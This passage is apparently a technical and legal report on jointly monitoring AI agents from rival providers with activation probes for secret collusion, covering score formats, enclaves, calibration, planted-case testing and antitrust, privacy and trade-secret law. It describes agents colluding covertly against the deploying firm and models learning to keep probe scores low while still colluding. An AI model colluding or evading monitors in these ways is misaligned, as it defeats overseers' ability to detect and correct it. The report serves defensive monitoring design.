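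The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools, such as the manufacturer's ordering system. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. MCP requests and results have a `_meta` field, where developers can add data under their own prefix. Two companies could therefore exchange scores through MCP without changing the standard.

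A formal extension would make the format common to everyone. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* explains that each extension now has its own identifier, maintainers and version numbers, and that client and server declare to each other which extensions they support. Extensions can be developed quickly. In November, the Model Context Protocol project published a draft extension for file transfers after about a month of work and expected to finalise it by the end of the year. A monitoring extension would take longer if competing providers had to agree on what it measures.

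The July release of MCP also affects how the manufacturer would match scores to orders. The release removes sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the protocol no longer supplies an identifier that links all the calls in one conversation, and the manufacturer has to create its own. The release also documents how to pass OpenTelemetry's tracing identifiers in `_meta`, which gives the manufacturer a standard way to send an identifier.

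The scores should go through OpenTelemetry, which can send them straight to a separate collector. The agents should not see their own scores, and anything in `_meta` passes through the software that runs the agents. For ordinary logs, MCP's maintainers have deprecated the protocol's logging feature and suggest OpenTelemetry as one replacement.

Neither Model Context Protocol nor OpenTelemetry verifies identity. According to Model Context Protocol's official schema, clients and servers report their own names, and nobody should rely on those names for security decisions. OpenTelemetry's provider name is likewise a best guess by the software that creates the record. A monitoring score would need a signature from the provider to verify where it came from.

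The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, covers messages between agents rather than tool calls. It also lets developers attach metadata and define extensions, so they could send a score with a message, though the same worry about agents seeing it applies. NIST, the US standards agency, began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026, and its first topics include agent security and identity.

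### Tools that read activations

Many organisations serve models with a program called vLLM. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) notes that the standard version gives no access to activations, and offers an add-on that provides it.

The UK AI Security Institute has written another vLLM add-on, vllm-lens. A user names the layers to read in an ordinary request, and the reply includes their activations. The package description, *vLLM-lens*, explains that vLLM processes many requests in one batch, so the add-on has to track which activations belong to which request. A provider's own monitor must do the same tracking, because a mistake could give the manufacturer a score for another customer's text.

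The tool can handle very large models. *vLLM-Lens* reports a test in which running three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations took 4 minutes and 26 seconds with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on 16 H100s. In another test, with a smaller model on one GPU, reading activations made vLLM about 20% slower, a much smaller slowdown than in the enclave test described earlier. The tool reads only the residual stream, the main vector that each layer updates and passes on, but that is all a standard linear probe needs.

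NNsight is more flexible. The user writes a short program that can read or change almost any value inside the model, and the library inserts those steps into the model's computation. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, runs these programs on open-weight models that it hosts, so researchers don't need their own hardware. The developers of vllm-lens found NNsight hard to debug, and found that its vLLM version ran about a tenth as fast as their own tool on one GPU. They say a forthcoming version of NNsight closes most of that gap.

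Flexibility is a drawback for a closed provider because someone would have to review each program, whereas software can automatically check that a request names a permitted layer. Both tools also return raw activations, which A has good reason to keep private. They are more useful inside each provider, where A could run its probe with one of them and send out only the score. Lin (2026, *Introducing*) released another engine of this kind in August and calls it standardised, but using the same tool inside each provider would not by itself make their scores comparable.

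### The Evaluation Instrumentation Interface

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a more ambitious design, an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface for outside evaluators. The model runs in trusted hardware, and the interface gives evaluators analytical signals without revealing the weights. Separate controls limit what data can leave, so that nobody can gradually extract the model. The paper describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, in the hope that more providers will find one acceptable. According to the paper, the interface still has to be built and tested, and a small pilot facility would be a good place to start.

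Pour Demain's evaluation architecture, which McCann-Sayles and Verma describe, shows what such an interface might offer. It has four kinds of access:

- Activation capture copies out the numbers at chosen layers.
- Steering adds a vector to the activations, to see how the model's behaviour changes.
- Expert-routing analysis shows which parts of the model handled each token, in models that use only some of their weights at a time.
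- Input gradients measure how strongly each part of the input affected the output.

Joint monitoring needs only the first of these, and the provider can keep the result. Steering an agent while it handles live orders would be dangerous because it changes what the agent does. The remaining two could help A's staff investigate an alarm.

A monitor's output is also easier to control than an evaluator's. An evaluator may want to export charts, samples or new measurements, any of which could conceal other information. A monitor always sends a short record in the same format, so software can reject anything that doesn't fit. The record should not name the layer that the probe reads. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that facts as basic as the size of a model's weights can be sensitive, and Trask and colleagues list software that hides a model's architecture as one of their next steps for enclave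 testing.

Providers face little outside pressure to build any of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders have very limited access to model internals, and only at the developer's discretion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues observe, does not define the term.

### A minimal score record

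The following record is an example for the purchasing workflow and is not part of any standard. Provider A would create one such record for each message its model writes.

| Field | Example | Closest OpenTelemetry attribute | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and message number | Order 4471, message 3 | `gen_ai.conversation.id` for the order | The monitor cannot match A's score with B's, or notice a missing one |
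| Agent | Negotiating agent | `gen_ai.agent.id` | The monitor may count one agent twice, or not know whom to ask about an alarm |
| Hash of the request and reply | 9f2c… | None | A can later claim that the score belonged to different text |
| Model version | A-Large, 3 November | `gen_ai.response.model` | An update makes the p-values wrong and nobody notices |
| Probe and calibration versions | Probe 4, calibration 7 | None | A can keep using an outdated probe |
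| Property tested | Secret collusion, definition 2 | `gen_ai.evaluation.name` | A may test for lying while B tests for collusion |
| Calibrated score | p between 0.01 and 0.05 | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` or its label | Scores from different models are not comparable |
| Evidence | A's signature and a commitment to the activations | None | A can send any score it likes and never face a check |

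The hash has to cover the request as well as the reply because activations depend on everything the model has read. If the hash covered only the reply, A could get a monitor score for the words "I approve this price" in a harmless conversation and attach that score to a corrupt one. The hash can't include A's hidden instructions and reasoning, because the manufacturer doesn't have them and so couldn't recompute the hash. A can commit to those separately for an auditor.

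Small differences in formatting would change the hash, so the parties must agree on an exact text format before hashing. If an outside company collects the records, they also need to include a secret key in the hash calculation. Otherwise that company could guess a short message, such as an approval with a price, and confirm the guess by hashing it.

A should send a record even when it has no score, and include the reason, such as a server fault. A missing score is neutral evidence only if the failure is unrelated to what the score would have been. Numbering the messages shows when a record is missing, and the manufacturer can check whether the rate of missing scores differs between ordinary orders and orders that later turn out to be corrupt.

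In a compact format, each record would take about 200 bytes, so 100,000 messages a month would produce about 20 MB. Nearly all of each record is identification and evidence, since the score, which is either one of four bands or "no score", fits in three bits. To protect the probe, A can hold the records until an order is complete and send them together before payment.

### Who defines collusion and who holds the test cases

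A field labelled "secret collusion" is useful only if A and B mean the same thing by it. For the purchasing workflow, the definition might be that two or more agents coordinate to change an order in a way the manufacturer has not approved, and conceal it. The definition also needs labelled examples of what doesn't count, such as an agent that refuses a corrupt instruction, or two agents that privately agree on a sensible delivery date. Mohsin and Rahman's probes misclassified these cases as collusion.

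The manufacturer knows best what it has approved, but a provider with thousands of customers will not train a probe for each. If a provider chose the definition by itself, it could pick a property its model rarely shows. A reasonable division of responsibility is for an independent body to maintain the definition and examples, and for each deployer to supply the honest traffic used for calibration. A purchasing firm and a hospital could then use the same probe with different calibrations.

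Providers need example cases to train their probes, but they must not see the cases used to test those probes. Outside testing usually requires either the evaluator to hand over its questions, which the provider may then see in advance, or the provider to hand over its weights (Google DeepMind, 2026). An independent body could publish the training cases and keep the test cases private, as MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute did with their prompts in the Gemini pilot.

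The enclave hid those prompts from Google, but test orders sent through A's ordinary service are readable on A's servers, and A could save them for training. Whoever holds the test cases would need to replace them after each use or run the tests in an enclave. Replacement is easier for purchasing, where the same scheme can be made to look different with new suppliers, products and prices, though a probe may still learn the scheme itself.

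### What happens when a model changes

An update to A's model can invalidate its probe or calibration, so the monitor should accept scores only from combinations of model, probe and calibration that have passed a test. Similarly, an MCP server that receives an unsupported protocol version number returns an error listing the versions it supports.

At 10,000 orders a month, the manufacturer would need about three days to collect 1,000 orders with the new model for calibration, and longer to check that they were honest. A could get a provisional calibration sooner by running stored honest conversations through the new model. But the new model's activations on messages it did not write may differ from its activations on messages it did.

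The simplest solution is for A to announce updates and keep the old version running for a few weeks. While the manufacturer recalibrates, it could send a small share of its orders to the new model and keep monitoring the rest as before. If A will not do this, the manufacturer should treat A's scores as missing after each update and rely on text monitoring and price checks until it has recalibrated.

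### Keeping the probe out of training

A shared probe gives each provider a reason to lower its model's score. Provider A could penalise its model during training whenever the probe raises an alarm. The model might learn not to collude, or it might learn to collude while keeping the probe's score low. If it learned the latter, the manufacturer would see fewer alarms and be worse off than before.

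This can happen without any intention to cheat. If A builds several candidate models and releases the one with the fewest alarms, it selects for low scores even though it never used the probe in training. Customers who complain about false alarms would also push A toward models with low scores.

The parties can agree not to train on the probe or use it to choose between models, but the manufacturer cannot confirm that A complies. An auditor could look for signs of a breach by training a second probe on different cases and never giving it to A's model developers. After each model update, the auditor would run both probes on the same staged orders. If the shared probe catches far fewer cases than before and the private one catches as many as before, the new model has probably learned to avoid the shared probe, although an ordinary change in its internals could have the same effect. Retraining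 the shared probe on the new model would help distinguish these explanations, because it should restore detection after an ordinary change. The auditor would eventually need to replace the private probe too, because any result it reports to A reveals a little about that probe.

### A conformance test with planted cases

A conformance test checks whether a product follows a standard. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has such tests for its development kits, which are ranked in tiers. Its Ruby kit passed every test before its 1.0 release.

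Part of a monitoring test could work the same way, because some answers are either right or wrong. Each record must have a valid signature and a hash that matches the message. The program that combines scores can be tested on known inputs. For example, if the p-values are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.60 in every round and are reported in the four bands described earlier, a program that multiplies e-values must raise the alarm in round three.

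Whether a probe detects collusion is a statistical question, and needs planted cases:

1. An independent tester fixes the pass marks in advance and writes collusion cases and honest comparison cases, which it keeps secret.
2. The manufacturer mixes them with its real orders, so that A and B receive them as ordinary traffic.
3. A and B return their usual records and commit to them before learning which orders were staged.
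4. The tester counts the cases caught and the false alarms, then has an auditor re-run a random sample to confirm that the scores are genuine.
5. The tester publishes the result with the model, probe and calibration versions. It expires when any of them changes.

For the last step, Schnabl and colleagues propose a public registry of test results signed by trusted hardware, where a deployer could look up a provider's result before buying.

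The pass mark has to allow for chance. Suppose the standard should accept probes that catch 86% of cases and reject those that catch 70%. With 100 planted cases and a pass mark of 79, the better probe would pass about 98% of the time and the worse one about 3%. If the standard allows at most 17 false alarms in 1,000 honest orders, a probe with a long-run false-alarm rate of 1% would nearly always pass, and one with a rate of 3% would fail about 99% of the time. The honest orders can combine real orders that the manufacturer's staff have checked with staged refusals and honest coordination.

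Agents do not always follow an instruction to collude. At the rate Rose and colleagues saw in their Core scenarios, the tester would have to stage about 140 collusion attempts to get 100 usable cases.

Deciding what to plant is harder. A probe can pass a test with instructed agents just by detecting the instruction, so the tester should report separate results for cases in which agents had the same instruction and chose whether to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman's best probe for such cases scored 45%, which would fall far short of a 79% pass mark. A standard written today could require providers to measure and publish this score, but could not yet set a demanding minimum.

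The test also needs cases with a hidden goal in a model's weights, since internal signals can add the most there. The manufacturer can create these cases for its open-weight record-keeping agent by fine-tuning a copy. Only A can modify the negotiating agent's model, so A would have to build the test case for its own probe or let the tester build it inside an enclave.

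## Staying within competition, privacy and trade-secret law

Competition law applies to the arrangement because Providers A and B compete with each other, privacy law because people wrote some of the messages behind the scores, and trade-secret law because each provider keeps its model's internals secret. These laws apply even though a score record holds little more than a number and some identifiers. A design that satisfies one law may still break another. Several of the rules are also under revision.

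### What competing providers may tell each other

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without weighing their effects. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which compares the benefits to competition with the harm. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that the rule of reason applies to exchanges of information, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most. Only a few companies sell leading AI models, so a court would look closely at what they tell each other.

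When A sends a score to the manufacturer, it is a supplier telling a customer about its own product, which rarely raises a problem under competition law. The risk begins when A's information reaches B, directly or through the manufacturer.

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. The European Commission's current guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which include a rewritten chapter on information exchange, came into force on 21 July 2023, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2023). Under these guidelines, B can face liability just for receiving A's sensitive information. Simmons & Simmons' *What’s in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* notes that a company can disclose information through a shared algorithmic tool, and that a recipient is normally treated as accepting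 the information unless it publicly distances itself from the disclosure or reports it. A joint monitor is a shared algorithmic tool. Sensitive information also covers more than prices. The law firm Steptoe includes technical information that could help with product development, a description that fits activations well.

The guidelines' advice on data pools suits joint monitoring. As Norton Rose Fulbright summarises it, each participant should see only its own data and the aggregated result, for example because an independent third party runs the pool. With only two providers, each could subtract its own score from a total to find the other's, so a neutral operator should release only the alarm and send it to the manufacturer.

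Exchanging only scores helps because a rival can learn almost nothing about A's prices, costs or research from the score band for one message. Some of the information sent with the score is more sensitive.

| Information | Should the manufacturer see it? | Should the rival provider see it? | What it could reveal to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score band for a message | Yes | No | Little on its own, but a long series would show how often A's model causes trouble |
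| Number of messages scored | Yes | No | How much the customer buys from A |
| Advance notice of a model update | Yes | No | A's launch plans |
| Activations and probe weights | No | No | How A's model works |
| Fee for monitoring | Yes, its own | No | A's prices |
| Definition of collusion and public training cases | Yes | Yes, once they are open to everyone | Nothing private |

Of these, the update notice probably needs the most care, because the manufacturer needs it to recalibrate but a rival could use it to time its own release.

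Having a neutral operator does not make every agreement lawful. If A and B agreed to suspend service together after an alarm, a court could treat that as a restriction of output. An agreement to turn away customers who refuse monitoring would look like a boycott, and an agreement on a common monitoring fee would look like price fixing. Each provider should decide independently how to respond to an alarm and what to charge. The manufacturer, as the customer, is free to demand monitoring from both.

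### The chatbot subscribers' lawsuit and the request for a waiver

The legal dispute over cooperation between AI companies has so far been about slowing down development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

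Amodei had expected the problem and, in his essay, asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

Both may be right, because they could be talking about different activities. An agreement to slow down limits what customers can buy, whereas a joint monitor leaves each provider free to release any model it likes. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports a related distinction by the plaintiffs, who object to companies agreeing to slow down but not to companies slowing down individually. Their complaint is only an allegation, but it shows how quickly private plaintiffs can base a lawsuit on public statements about safety.

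The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety within existing law. Such an organisation would be similar to the independent body that would maintain a monitoring interface. Another specialist warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Nobody asked the panel about monitoring, so its answers apply only indirectly.

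Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has been sceptical too. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at once. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another senior US official was more open, saying enforcers need to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

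A provider should defend a joint monitor mainly by arguing that it helps competition, rather than that it improves safety. A customer that can monitor agents from different vendors working together has less reason to buy them all from one vendor. Safety is a weaker defence. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that public safety arguments are weak even under the rule of reason, and one of the Chamber's experts pointed to a Supreme Court decision that may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

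### Legal protection available to a joint monitor

In December 2024, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC withdrew their general guidance to US companies on working with competitors. On 23 February 2026, they announced an inquiry into new guidance, according to NetChoice (2026), a trade association. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July.

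The uncertainty has already limited what AI companies discuss with each other. Just Security quotes testimony by the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that its members were cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

Companies that want more certainty can use two older procedures. They can ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which sets out how the department views a specific proposal, or notify the government of a joint venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and a company that loses pays only actual damages rather than triple damages. According to Just Security, both procedures are a poor fit for AI safety because business reviews often take months and researchers who find an urgent risk rarely have a formal contract.

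These objections are much weaker for joint monitoring, because the parties need a written contract anyway and will spend months on calibration and testing before the monitor handles a real order. However, the second procedure may cover only developing and testing probes, which looks like joint research, and not running a commercial monitor for years.

The U.S. Congress is considering stronger protection. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026. It would exempt companies that exchange information in good faith about certain AI security risks, such as AI that substantially reduces a deployer's or auditor's ability to monitor it, including through deception. Secret collusion could fit that definition.

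The manufacturer's purchasing monitor might still fall outside the bill, because all but an insubstantial part of the exchange would have to serve security, and the manufacturer also wants to avoid overpaying for parts. The bill does not protect exchanges of price or cost information, so score records should contain no prices. A company that relied on the exemption could still be sued, and would have to prove in court that it qualified.

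The bill's prospects are unclear. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In November, the Chamber's experts were still discussing whether an exemption was needed. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the administration's hostility to a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

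Agency guidance alone would not fully protect providers, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or states. An article in Just Security cites cybersecurity, where the agencies issued a reassuring statement in 2014 and Congress still had to pass an exemption in 2015. The people who wrote the article contributed to the new bill, so they have an interest in this argument. However, private plaintiffs did file the September lawsuit, which is consistent with it.

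### When activations and scores are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It has no exception for business contacts, so an email from a supplier's named sales representative is covered too.

A has the text of that email when it computes the activations, so the activations are very likely personal data for A as well. Whether a score is personal data is less clear, because it describes a state of the model. But the EU Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. If a high score leads the manufacturer to investigate the representative, the score relates to the representative through its effect.

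Whether a neutral operator also holds personal data depends on whether it can identify the people the data relates to. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

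The court held that a person's opinions always relate to that person. It also held that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people behind the codes. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data applies from the moment of collection and depends on whether the original collector can identify them. The board therefore had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

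The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way the GDPR does. No EU court appears to have ruled on activations or probe scores, so the table below applies the decision by analogy.

| What the party holds | Manufacturer | Neutral operator with no access to orders |
|---|---|---|
| Message text | Personal data if it names or describes anyone | The same |
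| Activations | Personal data if linked to such a message | Probably personal data, because the operator might recover the text |
| Score with a random order code | Personal data if the order leads to a person | Probably not, if the operator cannot look up the code |
| Monthly alarm count | Usually not | Usually not |

This is a strong reason to give the operator only scores. The order number in each record should be a random code, and the operator must not have the key to the message hashes. The manufacturer should still name the operator in its privacy notice, or at least describe that type of recipient.

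Scores can also count as decisions about people. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it to accept or refuse someone. The same could apply if the manufacturer automatically cancelled a self-employed supplier's order because of a high joint score. Having staff review each alarm reduces this risk, but only if they can overrule the monitor and sometimes do.

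### Who is responsible for the data, and what zero retention allows

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's instructions. The manufacturer is the controller for its purchasing workflow. Provider A is normally its processor, and remains one if it computes scores only on the manufacturer's instructions. If A also uses the scores to improve its own probe, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis.

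The organisation that writes the monitoring standard could also be responsible under data-protection law. The advertising association in *IAB Europe* (2024) had set binding rules for how websites record users' consent. The Court of Justice held that it could be a joint controller with its members even though it had no direct access to the data. An independent body that publishes a definition of collusion and some test cases probably has too little influence to be a joint controller. A consortium that dictates what every member must collect, how long to keep it and who receives it looks much more like the association.

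Many business customers also have a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. A can still compute a score, since the activations exist while the model runs, but it cannot keep activations or text for later spot checks or to help the manufacturer investigate an alarm.

To avoid this, the manufacturer could store the evidence. A would encrypt the activations for the last token of each message with a key that only A holds, send the encrypted file to the manufacturer and delete its own copy. The manufacturer could not read the file, but could send it back if a check or an alarm required it. A's signed commitment would show whether anyone had altered the file. The agreement would need a short clause allowing this storage, and A would need to keep the key for as long as the manufacturer might want an investigation.

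### Reading other people's messages

Interception law governs who may read a communication in transit. Since 1986, the US Wiretap Act has made it an offence to intentionally intercept an electronic communication, but it generally allows interception if one party consents. The manufacturer is a party to its suppliers' messages and can consent to A's monitoring. The Act defines a communication's contents to include any information about its meaning. A collusion score arguably qualifies, so the Act may cover the monitor even if its output is only two bytes.

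The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts how companies that offer communication or computing services to the public disclose the contents of customers' communications. Nobody has settled whether a model provider is such a company. A should therefore get the manufacturer's written consent before sending scores to an outside operator.

Some states, including California, require consent from every party to a communication. California's Invasion of Privacy Act lets people claim $5,000 per violation if someone reads their messages in transit without that consent. A company can often use an outside vendor as its tool, but courts disagree about when the vendor becomes an eavesdropper. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal court let a case proceed against Google over an AI product that listened to customer service calls. The court found it enough, at that early stage, that the plaintiffs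 had argued Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes.

Under that approach, a promise by A not to reuse messages would help less than a system that prevents reuse, such as an enclave that deletes the text and activations after scoring. The manufacturer should also tell its suppliers, before negotiations begin, that AI systems read and monitor their messages. This notice takes little effort and also covers privacy law's transparency duties.

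In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to prohibit the interception of communications over public networks without the consent of the users concerned. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed replacement for the directive. An agent that opens an email after it arrives is probably not intercepting it, but this depends on national law. A monitor that scored a live phone call with a supplier would be riskier.

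### Keeping trade secrets secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which member states had to implement by June 2018, uses a very similar test. Joint monitoring involves every party's secrets, including A's weights, the probes, the manufacturer's budget and the suppliers' prices.

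A trade secret stays protected when its owner shares it in confidence. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court stated that an owner loses its right by disclosing the secret to people who have no duty to protect it. Every recipient, including the neutral operator, the auditor and the company that hosts an enclave, therefore needs a confidentiality agreement. The manufacturer should also check its existing contracts, since it may have promised suppliers not to show their prices to anyone else.

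Score-only sharing is the easiest design to defend because the activations and weights never leave the provider. But recipients can use exact scores to reconstruct the probe, and trade-secret law does not by itself forbid this. Both the US Act and the EU directive generally allow people to study a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. The agreement should therefore ban reconstruction of the probe.

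An enclave would probably count as a reasonable measure, because it limits who can read the secret and records which software had access. But the physical attacks described earlier have been public since October 2025. A provider that placed its weights in a third party's building without checking who could physically access the machines might therefore struggle to show that its measures were reasonable. No court appears to have decided such a case.

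Auditors create a different risk because they can remember what they see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses evaluators who work inside an AI company with employee-like access. It suggests supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds the option of showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team, on site and under a stricter agreement. An auditor who checks both A and B needs at least these restrictions. Ideally, a different person would check each provider.

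### When the providers are in different countries

If A is American, B is Chinese and the manufacturer is German, export controls could apply to whatever leaves the United States or China.

US export rules control technology, which broadly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A score about a German purchase order is unlikely to qualify. Activations from an advanced model are more likely to, and weights are more likely still. The US Commerce Department created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, then announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In 2026, however, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, according to Just Security. The manufacturer therefore has to plan for losing, with little warning, both A's scores and the agent that runs on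 A's model.

Encryption helps only with some designs. Since 2016, US rules have not treated sending or storing properly encrypted unclassified technology as an export, as long as it stays encrypted until it reaches the intended recipient and nobody stores it in certain countries. This exclusion does not clearly cover computing on encrypted data abroad, and it is even less likely to cover a foreign enclave that decrypts A's weights to run them.

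China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and covers deploying restricted models overseas. The draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology made public through open-source releases. ChinaTalk reported that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

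Under the draft, B could probably serve its closed model from China and return a score with each answer, but it might need permission to put that model in an enclave in Germany. The manufacturer could still host Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot has already published its weights. Both countries' rules therefore make it easier to keep closed models in their home countries and send out scores, although the manufacturer then has to trust machines that each provider controls.

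### Laws that require monitoring or access

Some laws encourage openness, the EU AI Act most of all. Its definition of "provider" is broader than the one AI companies use, and includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. The manufacturer could therefore be a provider under the Act.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which do not normally include purchasing systems. If the manufacturer used three similar agents to choose between job applicants, the system would generally be high-risk. Article 25 would then require the manufacturer and each model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the manufacturer needs to comply. Article 72 would require the manufacturer to monitor the system in use and, where relevant, to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems.

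These provisions give a deployer its best legal argument for asking a provider for internal signals, but the argument is weak. Article 25 leaves trade secrets protected and bases the required help on the generally acknowledged state of the art, and collusion probes are too new and unreliable to qualify. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for uses such as hiring to December 2027 at the latest, so a deployer should confirm which date applies.

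The table lists the other main rules that push companies towards monitoring or outside access.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for | Does it reach a joint monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In application since 2 August 2025 | Documentation for companies that build on a model; for the most capable models, evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | No, the duties concern each model separately |
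| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Access for the Commission to evaluate a model, which can include source code | No, only the Commission can demand access |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Evaluations by qualified independent outsiders | No, it concerns evaluators, not customers |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework and reports of critical safety incidents | Only if an alarm uncovers such an incident |
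| Illinois' SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | A published safety framework and a yearly independent audit | Possibly, if a provider includes monitoring in its framework |

California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so an overpriced order would not qualify. The Illinois law may be more useful. As Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote it, the law requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance. If A stated in its framework that it runs a collusion probe on certain agents, an auditor might have to check that it does, so A may prefer to leave the statement out.

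In March 2026, the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since made voluntary commitments to host embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator could also re-run a random sample of A's messages and confirm the scores without moving the weights, though the existing plans focus on AI that the companies use internally.

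None of these rules requires joint white-box monitoring or gives an ordinary customer a right to signals from inside a rented model, so the manufacturer will have to obtain that right by contract.

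## Getting providers to agree, and acting on alarms

Sharing only score bands protects most of Provider A's secrets, but A may still refuse to sign a monitoring contract because of the cost, the liability, being compared with Provider B, or the small reward for going first. If both providers agree, someone has to run the monitor, sort through its false alarms and decide when to stop an agent.

### Why a provider might refuse

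A linear probe adds almost no computation, and an enclave causes a slowdown of 5% to 10%. Sending the scores when an order is complete would not delay the agents. Staff time probably costs more than computing, because A's engineers would have to recalibrate the probe after each model update, support an auditor and investigate alarms.

One mid-sized customer's spending wouldn't cover that work. If A's agent writes ten 1,000-token messages for each of 10,000 orders a month, at an assumed $20 per million tokens, the manufacturer pays A about $2,000 a month, which would cover only a few days of an engineer's time. A would have to offer monitoring as a standard product or build it for a much larger customer.

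Liability is a more serious worry. With a probe, A may have a high score on file for a corrupt order and no record of having acted on it, so it could no longer truthfully say that it had no warning. Contracts already tie liability to knowledge. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, for example, the company's promise to cover copyright claims against customers lapses if the customer should have known that an output was likely to infringe, or ignored the safety features. The manufacturer has the same problem, because a supplier or shareholder could later ask why it paid for an order after an alarm.

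A may also worry about being compared with B. Suppose both models take part in ten corrupt orders a month, but A's probe catches 86% of them and B's catches 45%. A's probe would raise about nine true alarms and B's four or five, so A would look worse even though its probe is better. The manufacturer should therefore compare providers by how many planted cases they catch, not by how many alarms they raise.

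The last objection, that a joint monitor achieves little until others join, is only partly true. In the earlier calculation, where collusion raises both agents' scores by two standard deviations, A's probe alone would catch about 37% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding B's score raises this to 69%, so the first provider to join supplies more than half of the benefit. But A bears the cost of a benefit that goes to the manufacturer, so going first makes commercial sense for A only if customers will pay for it or choose A because of it.

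### What current contracts allow

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard contracts let the provider monitor the customer but give the customer no right to signals from inside the model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their compliance. OpenAI's services agreement lets the company use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse.

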